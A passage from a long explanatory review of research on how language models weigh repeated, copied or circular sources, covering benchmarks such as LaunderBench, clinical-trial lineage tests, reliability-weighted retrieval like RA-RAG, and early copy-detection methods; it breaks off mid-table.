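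Schuster and colleagues also measured the probability the models assigned to an answer's letter, without letting them reason or write a reply. They acknowledge that other methods could give different results. Real conflicts seldom involve two equally plausible tables. The claim that the moon landings never happened, for example, contradicts much other knowledge. Invented facts are closer to the claims found in a data void.

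Another limitation is that none of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might use information about sources better. The open models had at most 72 billion parameters, and Metales and colleagues used Gemini models from 2025. The tested models also differed too much to assume that a result for one applies to the others.

A chatbot can also tell the user that its documents disagree, which a yes-or-no test doesn't allow. When Naphade asked models whether a set of documents contained a conflict, the models detected it at least 89.8% of the time. They were less accurate at identifying which side each document supported, particularly when nearly all the documents supported the same side.

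## Can models tell copies from independent sources?

Most of the documents in these experiments didn't show where their claims came from, so the models may have counted copies because they couldn't recognize them as copies. Metales and colleagues did add notes about a common origin, but the notes had little effect on two of the four models. Several studies from autumn 2026 tested this more thoroughly by giving models the information needed to trace a claim to its origin.

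### A melting point that nobody measured

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 cases in which five web pages repeat a claim about something invented and every citation leads back to one weak origin. In one case, a user asks for the melting point of Karneth bronze and how well established the figure is. A metals encyclopedia gives 924 °C and describes the figure as well established. An alloy reference site, a foundry news site and a materials fact sheet give the same figure with similar confidence. All four cite the fifth page, a hobbyist's blog. The blogger, who melts scraps in a garage furnace, never got a clean thermometer reading and offers 924 °C as a hunch.

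GPT-4o-mini had all five pages in its context, each marked with the pages it cited, but still answered that the figure was "well established, as it is widely documented across multiple sources".

Nearly every case has a matching control with the same claim but better evidence. For Karneth bronze, the control includes a laboratory measurement and a certified registry entry that don't cite each other. Without the controls, a model that labeled every claim doubtful would get a perfect score.

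Twelve models answered the questions in early July 2026. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, labeled whether each answer presented the claim as established. Five human volunteers also labeled 72 of the answers, and GPT-4.1-mini agreed with their majority on that point every time.

| Model | Weak claims presented as established | Well-supported claims presented as established |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
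| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |

The last five models rejected nearly all the weak claims but accepted most of the well-supported controls, so they weren't just being cautious. Sonnet accepted fewer controls partly because of the test itself. In 13 of its 20 rejections, it objected to the pages' obviously artificial web addresses. When the question no longer asked about the strength of the evidence, it accepted 94 of the 96 controls.

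The six models that accepted the most weak claims usually justified their answers by repetition, citing agreement among several sources in 79% of them.

The arrangement of the citations mattered too. GPT-4.1 accepted 33 of the 34 weak claims when the pages formed a single chain, each citing the next. It accepted 22 of 33 when two apparently separate chains met at the same origin, but only 7 of 33 when every page cited the origin directly, as in the Karneth case. The cases also differed in subject and wording, which may explain some of the difference.

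Claude Opus wrote the original cases, which could have favored Claude models, so Jiao and colleagues had o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 30 more each. The five strictest models accepted none of the new weak claims, while the other commercial models still accepted some. But the average for the five more credulous commercial models fell from 67% to 31% and 39% on the two new sets, and Qwen2.5 32B, which had accepted 70 of the 100 original claims, accepted 2 of the 30 written by o3. The division between strict and credulous commercial models is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

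### Changing only the citations

A model could do well on these cases without tracing citations. The blogger admits to guessing, so a model can reject the claim on that basis even if it fails to detect that the other four pages rely on the blog.

To separate the two explanations, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of cases in which all the pages have the same neutral style. The cases in each pair differ in only two citation links. In one case, the pages that make the claim all lead back to a single registry entry, and in the other they lead back to two independent entries.

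| Model | Claims accepted with one origin | Claims accepted with two origins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers decisively when the links changed. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini accepted nearly every claim. The two Qwen models accepted slightly fewer claims with two origins than with one, but the difference could be due to chance. Jiao and colleagues later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepted 18 claims with one origin and 99 with two.

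A single official record can be good evidence, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to accept a claim that rests on one registry entry. The test measures whether a second origin changes how often a model accepts a claim, and for most of these models it made little or no difference. But a model that already accepts nearly every claim with one origin can't accept many more with two, so its result doesn't prove that it ignores citations.

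Haiku and Sonnet had almost perfect scores on the first test, but on this one they accepted more than half of the claims with a single origin. They had apparently been reacting to how the weak origins were worded. Another version of the test supports this explanation. When the pages at the end of the citations described the claim as a personal guess, none of the twelve models accepted more than 4 of 100 claims, whether the claims had one origin or two.

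Noticing an admission of guesswork is useful, but it doesn't help when the original source gives no sign that it is unreliable. The Wikipedia article about Alan MacMasters, for example, didn't mention that a student had made him up.

### Knowing the origin without using it

Some models could identify a shared origin but still ignored it in their answers. Jiao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly which pages in the neutral cases were the origins. It named and counted them correctly in 84 of the 100 cases with one origin and 97 of those with two, yet it accepted 98 claims in each version.

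To find the missing step, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini progressively more help on 30 of the weak-origin cases, keeping the pages in its context throughout.

| Help given to GPT-4o-mini | Weak claims presented as established |
| --- | --- |
| A list of which page cites which (the citation graph) | 22 of 30 |
| The page or pages where the citations end | 6 of 30 |
| Its own written analysis of the citations | 4 of 30 |
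| The type of source, or how strongly it may state the claim | 0 of 30 |

The list of citations contains enough to show that the pages have one origin, but the model rarely drew that conclusion from it. The model did best when someone else had already drawn the conclusion. In the Karneth case, it gave a cautious answer without the list but called the figure established once it had the list.

Telling models to reason step by step did little to stop them from accepting weak claims. When Jiao and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o-mini still accepted 89% of the weak claims and GPT-4.1-mini accepted 63%. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to trace the sources was enough to correct it.

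Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap in tasks that don't involve sources. They asked models to check a proposed answer to a logic problem, and separately asked them to solve the problem with the same answer given as a suggestion. When solving, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when checking.

Their experiments on the models' internal activity suggest how this can happen. In a Llama model, the researchers could read from that activity whether the model had judged the proposed answer valid, but altering the activity hardly changed the model's answers. Similar changes did affect a Gemma model's answers. So a model can contain the right judgment without using it to answer. Nobody has yet tested whether the same gap exists when a model judges whether two web pages share an origin.

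### Two papers from one trial

Medical research has a subtler version of the problem, because a single clinical trial often produces several papers. A later paper may add useful analysis, but it covers the same patients, so it doesn't confirm the result the way a second trial would.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested models on real papers in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. In one example, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines, and the first evidence was the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 two more papers, a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial called ARISE. When they asked which was independent of the first report, the model chose ARISE in all ten attempts.

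In five separate conversations, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the main STRIVE report and the later STRIVE analysis and asked it to assess the combined evidence. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration every time. It made the same error in all its attempts with papers on an asthma drug and on a kidney disease treatment, for a total of 15 errors in 15 attempts. However, it correctly discounted documents that were exact repeats of earlier ones.

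GPT-5.5 had been one of the best models at following citations in LaunderBench. The difference may be that a web page that cites another looks like a copy, whereas a second paper from the same trial has its own title, authors and analysis. The second paper reports data directly, and a reader has to notice that the data came from the same patients.

Krishna and colleagues also told the models to combine the evidence by trial and labeled each paper with its trial. They tested this on two new subjects, early treatment of HIV and a drug combination for lung cancer. On each subject, GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still credited the papers that came from a second trial. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the error in all five attempts on each subject even with the instruction and labels.

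The study's direct tests of shared origins covered only five subjects, and asking the same question five times shows only whether a model answers it consistently. The researchers also rejected many replies from the smaller models for not following the required format. GPT-5.5 clearly made errors in these examples, but the study can't show how often it would make them across medicine.

### One record, two messengers

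*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measures how much different kinds of information influence a model's choice. It uses 500 invented situations in which observers disagree about something, such as where an object is or who has been given a task. Messengers only repeat what the observers recorded.

The researchers changed the reports in three steps. They first repeated a message, then had a second messenger pass on the same record, and finally had each of the two messengers pass on a separate record. Only the last step adds evidence, so a model that judged sources well would respond mainly to that step. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often seven of the 13 models chose a particular answer.

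| Model | Message repeated | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.3 | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

All seven models responded most to the separate record. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal pattern, with almost no response to the first two steps. Claude Opus 4.7 moved 17.3 points when a message was repeated, more than half its response to new evidence. Repetition moved GPT-6 Sol strongly in the opposite direction, as though repeating a message made it less convincing.

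These results are more encouraging than those of Krishna and colleagues, probably because the invented situations make clear which record each message came from. When asked directly where the messages came from and how good the records were, all seven models were right at least 97% of the time. Differences in understanding therefore can't explain why a separate record influenced GPT-5.4 nearly four times as much as Qwen3.8-27B.

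The same model can respond to independence in one situation but not in another. In a second set of tests, Zhang and colleagues varied the independence of the reports, the observers' track records and the quality of the evidence. Independence changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol relied almost entirely on track records, which changed its choices by 94.3 points.

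That isn't necessarily a mistake. The observers with poor records had been right in four of eight earlier cases, which is no better than guessing between two answers, so a second report from such an observer adds nothing, even if it is independent. But where the observers had been right in seven of eight cases, a second independent report should have counted as further evidence.

Track records also gave the clearest example of a model recognizing a difference between sources without using it. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the observer with the better record 99.5% of the time, but its choices did not change at all when the researchers swapped the two observers' records.

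Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use information they already had. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts just before the question increased the effect of swapping the track records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the facts as a ledger made almost no further difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence increased the effect to 64.4 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the rule hardly changed the effect of track records but increased the effect of separate records from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

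Across these studies, a model's ability to identify a shared origin did not reliably predict whether it would discount the copies. Stating the conclusion or giving a rule closed the gap between identifying and discounting copies in some models, but not all.

Such help can also make a model discount good evidence. *Copies or Sources?*, another study from October 2026, compared models' judgments with exact probabilities. According to Shao and colleagues' summary, adding statements about sources could weaken the effect of documents that were not copies by 0.04 to 0.12 on a log-odds scale. This loss is small, between one and three percentage points for a claim at 50%.

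### The same words in one record or four

When documents don't show their origins, a model may take the number of separate documents as a clue. Search systems often split a long page into passages, so one page can look like several.

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words from one document, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words each. Splitting the text made the models 10 to 33 percentage points more likely to favor the answer it supported. Combining text from four different sources into one record reduced its influence by 9 to 32 points.

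Some of this came from the formatting. Four records have more headings and labels than one, which might make the side with four look more substantial. When Liu and colleagues kept the amount of formatting the same, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points but were still in the expected direction in all 16 comparisons.

The pattern was less regular when the four records were all written from one product campaign's brief, in different styles. Presenting them separately instead of together increased their influence by 10 to 27 points in three models but reduced it by 4 points in Mistral 7B. The order of the records sometimes mattered much more. In Qwen3-8B, combining four independent records reduced their influence by 41 points in one order and increased it by 50 points in the other. For small models at least, how a search system splits and arranges text can have as much effect as the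 number of independent sources.

### Passing the conclusion to another model

In many research systems, one model summarizes the web pages and another writes the answer from that summary. The summary can leave out a warning that a claim's original source is weak.

Jiao and colleagues tested this on their 100 weak-origin cases. A model read the pages, wrote a short briefing and labelled the type of source, for example as "single unverified origin". It then wrote an answer without access to the pages, using either the briefing alone or the briefing and the label. In a final version, it received a briefing and label from Claude Opus.

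| Model | Cases it labeled as weak or circular | Weak claims accepted from its own briefing | With its own label added | With a briefing and label from Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognized 97 of the 100 weak cases when it had to label them, but its briefings usually didn't mention the problem. Adding its own label reduced the number of weak claims it accepted from 76 to 3. The label helped GPT-4o-mini much less because that model had mislabeled most of the weak cases.

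With the briefing and label from Opus, all four models also accepted all 96 well-supported claims. They were following the label, so this doesn't mean that they had become better at judging sources. To confirm this, Jiao and colleagues used labels from GPT-4.1-mini, which had wrongly described 41 of the weak cases as having independent sources. The four models accepted the claim in 159 of the 164 answers based on a wrong label and in none of the 236 based on a correct one.

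The label worked equally well as a data field or a fixed English sentence. When Opus instead explained the sourcing in its own words, the models still rejected every weak claim but accepted only 344 of the 384 well-supported ones, because Opus's briefings sometimes added further doubts.

The method is useful because one capable model can check the sources for several cheaper ones, but any mistake it makes spreads to all of them. Some models, such as Mistral 7B, would be poor choices for the job. Mistral 7B labeled all 100 weak cases correctly, but only because it called almost everything weak, including 95 of the 96 controls. Jiao and colleagues tested briefings with a single claim each, so a long report that mixes strong and weak claims could be harder to label.

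### Do newer models do better?

The simplest form of the error seems to be disappearing. Every version of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in LaunderBench accepted most of the weak claims, while GPT-5.5 accepted none. Less expensive models have improved too, as GPT-5-mini rejected all 100 weak claims and accepted all 96 controls. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same, while the older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 29 weak claims.

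Newer models don't seem to be getting steadily better at weighing independent evidence. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a separate record changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 58.7 points, Qwen3.6-27B's by 26.0 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 20.0. GPT-6 Sol also responded less than GPT-5.4. Smaller responses aren't always worse, however.

Newer models do very well when the problem only requires calculation. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol six reports from two sources and told them how reliable and how closely related the reports were. Judging by the published figures, both models' probabilities were almost exactly right when reports from the same source erred independently, even before the models received any instruction about counting sources. This suggests that the remaining difficulty is noticing that documents are related and accounting for it without being told to.

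The evidence suggests that a strong recent model is unlikely to call a claim established when its source is openly speculative, but it may still count two papers from one trial as two independent confirmations, as GPT-5.5 did.

### When the citations are missing

The pages in LaunderBench show exactly which other pages they cite, but web pages often don't. In the hotel example, even a model that followed every link couldn't trace the claim past the question-and-answer page, which named no source. Publication dates and similar wording can help reconstruct a missing link but can also mislead.

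Two short news items may describe an explosion in the same few words because each reporter spoke to a different witness, or because both took the details from one post. Liu and colleagues prove that if the visible text is identical in both situations, no method that uses only the text can always tell them apart. The system needs outside information, such as a record of who spoke to whom.

The original source may also be missing from the search results. In a small pilot, Jiao and colleagues removed the original page, which contained a caveat, and left only the confident copies. GPT-4o-mini then presented the claim as established in 23 of 30 cases and Claude Haiku in 5. When the original page was present, GPT-4o-mini did so in 2 cases and Claude Haiku in none.

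Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases of circular sourcing or copying, including Alan MacMasters's toaster, the Brazilian aardvark and the Casio watch. When the models were given only pages that repeated the claim, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 claims as established and Claude Opus presented one. When they were also given a page that explained where the claim had come from, GPT-4o-mini presented one as established and Claude Opus presented none.

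For ten of the cases, the researchers instead added the old Wikipedia revision where the false claim first appeared, unsourced. GPT-4o-mini treated these revisions as further support and still presented seven of the ten claims as established, the same number as without the revisions.

These 20 cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose them from errors that people had already exposed. Exposure also affected the results, because Opus sometimes avoided the error by recalling a published debunking that wasn't among its documents. It could not do this for a false claim that nobody had investigated.

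## Does weighting sources by reliability help?

A search system may have information about who published a claim even when nobody has traced the claim to its origin. Source weighting gives a document more influence on the answer the more reliable its source is. The weights can come from outside, such as from a company that rates news outlets or an official list of approved websites. A system can also estimate them from the documents by checking how often each source agrees with the others.

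Outside reliability ratings add information that the search results lack, but someone has to produce them. Agreement between sources is easier to measure, but weighting by it favors the majority, and sources can form a majority by copying each other.

Even correct reliability weights can't make up for enough copies if the system counts each copy as independent evidence. Suppose two independent sources, each right 90% of the time, support a yes-or-no claim that starts at even odds. Together they multiply the odds by 9 × 9, or 81. A third source, right 60% of the time, denies the claim, which divides the odds by 1.5. If ten pages copy the denial and the system treats them as independent, it divides the odds by 1.5 eleven times, for a total of about 86, and rates the claim slightly more likely to be false than true.

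### Ratings of news outlets

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested whether outside ratings of sources help when search results conflict. They took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 identified 611 claims with pages on both sides. In one case, Mehr News Agency reported that Paul Pogba had quit France's football team over remarks by President Macron, while the BBC reported that Pogba called the story fake. The resulting dataset is called CONFACT.

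The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses the bias and factual accuracy of news outlets. The researchers used them at three stages:

- Before ranking, they removed documents from sources with low credibility.
- During ranking, they scored each passage as relevance + β × credibility, where β sets how much credibility matters.
- When the model wrote its answer, they put a description of each source's record next to its passage.

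| Use of the ratings | LLaMA-3.1 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove sources with low credibility | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Add credibility to the ranking score | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describe each source to the model | 68.0 | 73.1 |

These scores are macro-F1, which weights performance on true and false claims equally. Accuracy would be misleading because most of the claims are false, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. The models' accuracy was almost exactly the same when they answered from each passage separately and took a majority vote.

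Describing the sources improved the score by about two points. The paper's text mentions a 10% gain for LLaMA-3.1, but the detailed results don't support it. When that model reasoned step by step, it scored 68.5 without the descriptions and 68.3 with them.

Adding credibility to the ranking made the results worse. Ge and colleagues explain that the most credible source may not have the most relevant evidence, and that removing a weak source can also remove evidence the model needs for comparison. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports more success with a similar method on 120 health documents, but its test relied on the assumption that unreliable documents can be identified by their listed source type alone.

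### Getting models to use reliability labels

Older models could also identify the more reliable source but didn't rely on it. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, wrote 125 questions about things that don't exist, such as a project to edit leopards' genes. Each model was given two conflicting pages, one supposedly from Wikipedia and the other from the blogging site WordPress. The researchers then swapped the source names. When the models explained their reasoning, the swap had no significant effect on any of the eight models' answers, although most of the models mentioned the sources. When asked directly, the models identified Wikipedia as more reliable.

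Training can make a model follow credibility labels. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) prepared about 15,000 examples in which every document was labelled as having high, medium or low credibility. They had GPT-3.5 write explanations that used the labels to reach the correct answer, then trained smaller models to produce such explanations. They tested the trained models on questions about news, giving them a mixture of real and invented articles.

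When 75% of the articles were fake, Mistral 7B answered 20.4% of the questions correctly without reliability labels and 31.5% with them. A trained version answered 61.3% correctly. Without that training, labels raised ChatGPT's score from 23.1% to 40.8% but lowered LLaMA-2-70B's from 43.0% to 27.9%.

The labels in this news test were always right, because the researchers marked their own invented articles as low in credibility and articles from reputable news websites as high. The training examples had used labels based on a document's relevance to the question, so the model had learned to follow credibility labels in general and would presumably follow wrong ones too.

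Prompts take less compute than training but are less effective. Schuster and colleagues found that a prompt that mentioned only credibility reduced repetition bias slightly less than one that also warned about repetition. With either prompt, only Llama 3.1 70B ranked the sources as it had without repetition.

The more successful training method used two copies of a small Gemma model. One copy was left unchanged, and the other was trained to match the first copy's answers to conflicts without repetition, even when one table appeared twice. Combined with the credibility prompt, this reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when the conflicting sources were government agencies and social media users. The training examples had included only newspapers and named people as sources, so the improvement carried over to new types of source.

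### How much should a label change?

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) argues that reliability labels should affect a fact-checking model's confidence and whether it looks for more evidence, but not its verdict. The paper's TrustSwap test swaps high and low reliability labels without changing the documents.

One claim was that ICE, the US immigration agency, had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from the agency's website, 5,396 and 5,872. A small Qwen3 model accepted the claim when the website had a high reliability label, but answered that there was not enough information when it had a low one.

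Across 1,584 claims, the models' confidence and requests for more evidence almost always changed in the intended direction. But changing the labels also altered 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts, and up to 50% of those from Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model.

Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information", which is a defensible response to a less reliable source. Switches between "supports" and "refutes" are harder to justify. In one model, 74% of these switches happened on claims with no low-rated sources, where the swap lowered every high label. Learning that all the best sources are unreliable is a reason to doubt the original verdict, but not to reverse it.

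However, labels should sometimes be allowed to affect the verdict. If two outlets contradict each other and neither offers evidence that a reader can check, their track records may be the only reason to believe one over the other. Under Bayes' rule, reversing those records should then reverse the conclusion. Su and colleagues' rule makes more sense when the text contains the evidence itself, or when someone could have tampered with the labels. How a system should choose which source to follow is still an unresolved question, according to the review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026).

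Stating the rule in the prompt made the verdicts less stable. On the main dataset, it increased the share of changed verdicts in a trained 4-billion-parameter model from 8.9% to 20.0%. Nearly all the changes involved the verdict "not enough information", probably because the prompt also advised the model to request another search when it had only low-rated sources.

Training on both versions of each claim, with the same correct verdict, reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8%. The same method had no detectable effect in a larger, 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary fact-checking training had made the larger model more dependent on labels, raising its share of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0%. Every training claim with a low-rated source was false, so the model may have learned to use the label as a shortcut.

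### Estimating reliability from agreement

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, a system that needs no outside reliability ratings. It first compares the sources on a set of test questions.

1. The system groups documents by source and collects questions that the documents should answer, such as what causes COVID-19.
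2. A language model answers each question separately from each source's documents. One program replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and another groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the system adds up the weights behind each answer and selects the answer with the highest total.
4. It calculates how often each source agreed with the selected answers, ignoring questions to which the source gave no answer.
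5. It turns these shares into new weights and repeats the third and fourth steps until the weights stop changing or it reaches a set number of rounds.

If source *i* agreed with the selected answers in a share *w*ᵢ of cases and there are *N* sources, its new weight is

*v*ᵢ = *N* × *w*ᵢ − 1.

With five sources, one that always agrees gets a weight of 4, and one that agrees 60% of the time gets 2. A source that agrees 20% of the time, the rate expected from choosing at random among five answers, gets 0.

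RA-RAG starts with the highest-rated source and works down until it has found a few sources with relevant answers (four in the main experiments). It then takes a weighted majority vote among them. With 1,000 sources, stopping early reduced calls to the language model from 1,000 to fewer than nine per question, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The researchers tested the system on artificial sources. In one experiment, reliable sources gave correct information 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B with nine sources.

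| Unreliable sources | Simple majority vote | RA-RAG | Weighted vote using true reliabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did well even when seven of the nine sources were unreliable, because the researchers had generated each source independently. An unreliable source gave one of nine wrong answers at random, so two of them seldom gave the same one. The reliable sources repeatedly gave the same answers as each other, which allowed the system to identify them.

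Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by comparing their claims with articles from Google News. The estimates were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, and the true figures were 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. There was plenty of news coverage to check these claims against, especially the politicians'. The researchers acknowledge that specialized topics are harder because fewer sources cover them, which would also be a problem in a data void.

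### When the copies form a majority

Rating sources by how often they agree can give exactly the wrong ratings when sources copy each other. Suppose five sources answer ten questions. A and B work independently and are always right. C is right on six questions, and D and E copy all of C's answers.

All five sources agree on the six questions that C gets right. The wrong answer wins by three votes to two on the other four. RA-RAG's method then rates each source by how often it agreed with the winning answers.

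| Source | Correct answers | Agreement with winning answers | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 |
| C | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 |
| D (copies C) | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 |
| E (copies C) | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 |

In the next round, the wrong answer wins each of the four disputed questions by 12 to 4 instead of 3 to 2. The same answers win, so the ratings don't change and the process stops. If the system then consults only the four highest-rated sources, it drops A or B and the vote becomes 12 to 2. Asking more questions wouldn't help if the copying continued, because the system would only measure more precisely how often each source agrees with the winning answers, rather than how often it is right.

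Outside information can change which side the method settles on by changing the starting weights. If a trusted rating gave A and B a starting weight of 2 each, they would win the disputed questions by 4 to 3. The system would then rate A and B at 10 out of 10 and the others at 6 out of 10, and A and B would win the next round by 8 to 6.

But even this would fail with one more copy of C. Of the six sources, four would then be C and its copies, and RA-RAG's formula would give them a combined weight of 10.4, against 10 for A and B, even if it had every source's true reliability. If the system counted C and its copies as one source, A and B would win 2 to 1 without any reliability ratings, but it would need to know which sources had copied which.

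### Disputes over who rates the sources

Whoever sets external reliability ratings gains influence over the answers. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, warn that restricting sources can threaten open access to information, particularly when a public body does it. They suggest that users could instead choose which websites a system may search. Schuster and colleagues add that special interests can capture official institutions, and that members of marginalized groups are sometimes more credible than the official view that drowns them out.

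These are good reasons to publish the ratings and let people challenge them. But leaving sources unrated isn't neutral either, because if every page counts equally, whoever publishes the most pages has the most influence.

Trusted outlets also make mistakes, as the BBC did with the Casio watch. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources in CONFACT as unreliable. A rating describes a source's general record, so it can't show which of the source's articles are wrong.

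A source's high reliability rating should therefore count in favor of its claim but not settle the question alone. A source that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds that its claim is true by 19. Three independent sources that are each right 75% of the time multiply the odds by 27, so together they should outweigh the more reliable source when they contradict it.

Many sources have no rating, so Ge and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of them from search results. Adding these descriptions slightly improved the direct answers of LLaMA-3.1 and Mistral, but using them to remove sources lowered LLaMA-3.1's score from 66.3 to 62.3. The researchers concluded that ratings by people were still more reliable. If a system treats unrated sources as unreliable, it penalizes new websites and outlets in languages that the rating company doesn't cover.

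Someone with little standing may be the first to report the truth. A system that discarded low-rated sources would have removed Adam's Reddit post about the toaster hoax and kept the books and newspapers that repeated the hoax.

Keeping such a source and searching for more evidence could still turn up support for its claim. Su and colleagues similarly propose that a low label should lead to another search. Pan and colleagues found that their trained model, which kept documents with low labels, did better than untrained models that received only documents without low labels, though the training may explain some of the difference.

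A page can imitate a reliable source. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that when models that read both text and images judged an article's credibility, the outlet's name or logo could outweigh the evidence in the article. The paper measured how far the outlet outweighed the article as a ratio, which fell from 1.79 to 0.05 when the models were told to ignore the publisher. But a model that ignores the publisher also cannot use a genuine source's good record.

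Good design can have a similar effect. Chiang and Lee showed Claude 3 Haiku, an early 2024 model, screenshots of two conflicting pages. It answered "no" 79.2% of the time when the page supporting "no" had a polished layout and the other was plain, but 10.4% when they swapped the layouts.

A search system can reduce this risk by basing its label on the web address it retrieved, instead of on names or logos on the page. This wouldn't help if someone had taken over the real website or account. Hwang and colleagues mention that their method needs periodic updates and could keep trusting a hacked account until the next one.

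### Source weighting in search assistants

Bing's use of credibility in its ranking affects which pages reach Copilot, but it doesn't determine how much weight the model gives each page.

Einarsson and colleagues documented in more detail a much smaller assistant, Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. They tested it before its relaunch for a referendum in August 2026. It used Google's Gemini models, either with web search or with the service's own archive of expert articles. In web-search mode, the prompt included a list of trusted websites to prefer and an instruction to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

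The researchers asked 287 questions with the list in the prompt and again without it. The list raised the share of citations to listed websites from 12% to only 21%. Unlisted websites can be reliable, but reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they examined (35%). None of the service's 287 web-search answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source.

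These problems were hard to detect from the writing, because answers with flagged sources were not significantly worse at addressing the question or significantly less fluent in Icelandic.

Restricting the model to the service's own archive gave the service more control over sources, but the model could answer fewer questions. Reviewers judged that 48.5% of the archive-based answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of those from web search. The archive dated from 2011 to 2013, and when it lacked the information, the model usually reported this. Among the answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the archive publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% from the web.

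## Can copies be found and discounted before they sway the answer?

Reliability ratings can't stop a group of copies from outweighing better sources unless the system can also identify which sources copied which. Website owners seldom disclose copying, but shared mistakes can reveal it. Two restaurant guides that list the same correct phone number may each have checked it, but if they list the same wrong number, one probably copied the other or both copied a third source.

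In 2009, *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, turned this idea into a method for finding the truth among conflicting databases. Their research group was responding to problems like the premature obituary of Steve Jobs, which *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions among the stories that had recently spread across many web sources.

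### What shared mistakes reveal

The method compares two sources on every question both answer. It calculates how probable their answers would be if the sources worked independently, and how probable they would be if one copied from the other. The table uses the settings from Dong and colleagues' main test on real data: a source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source.

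| Answers from the two sources | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | multiplied by 1.2 |
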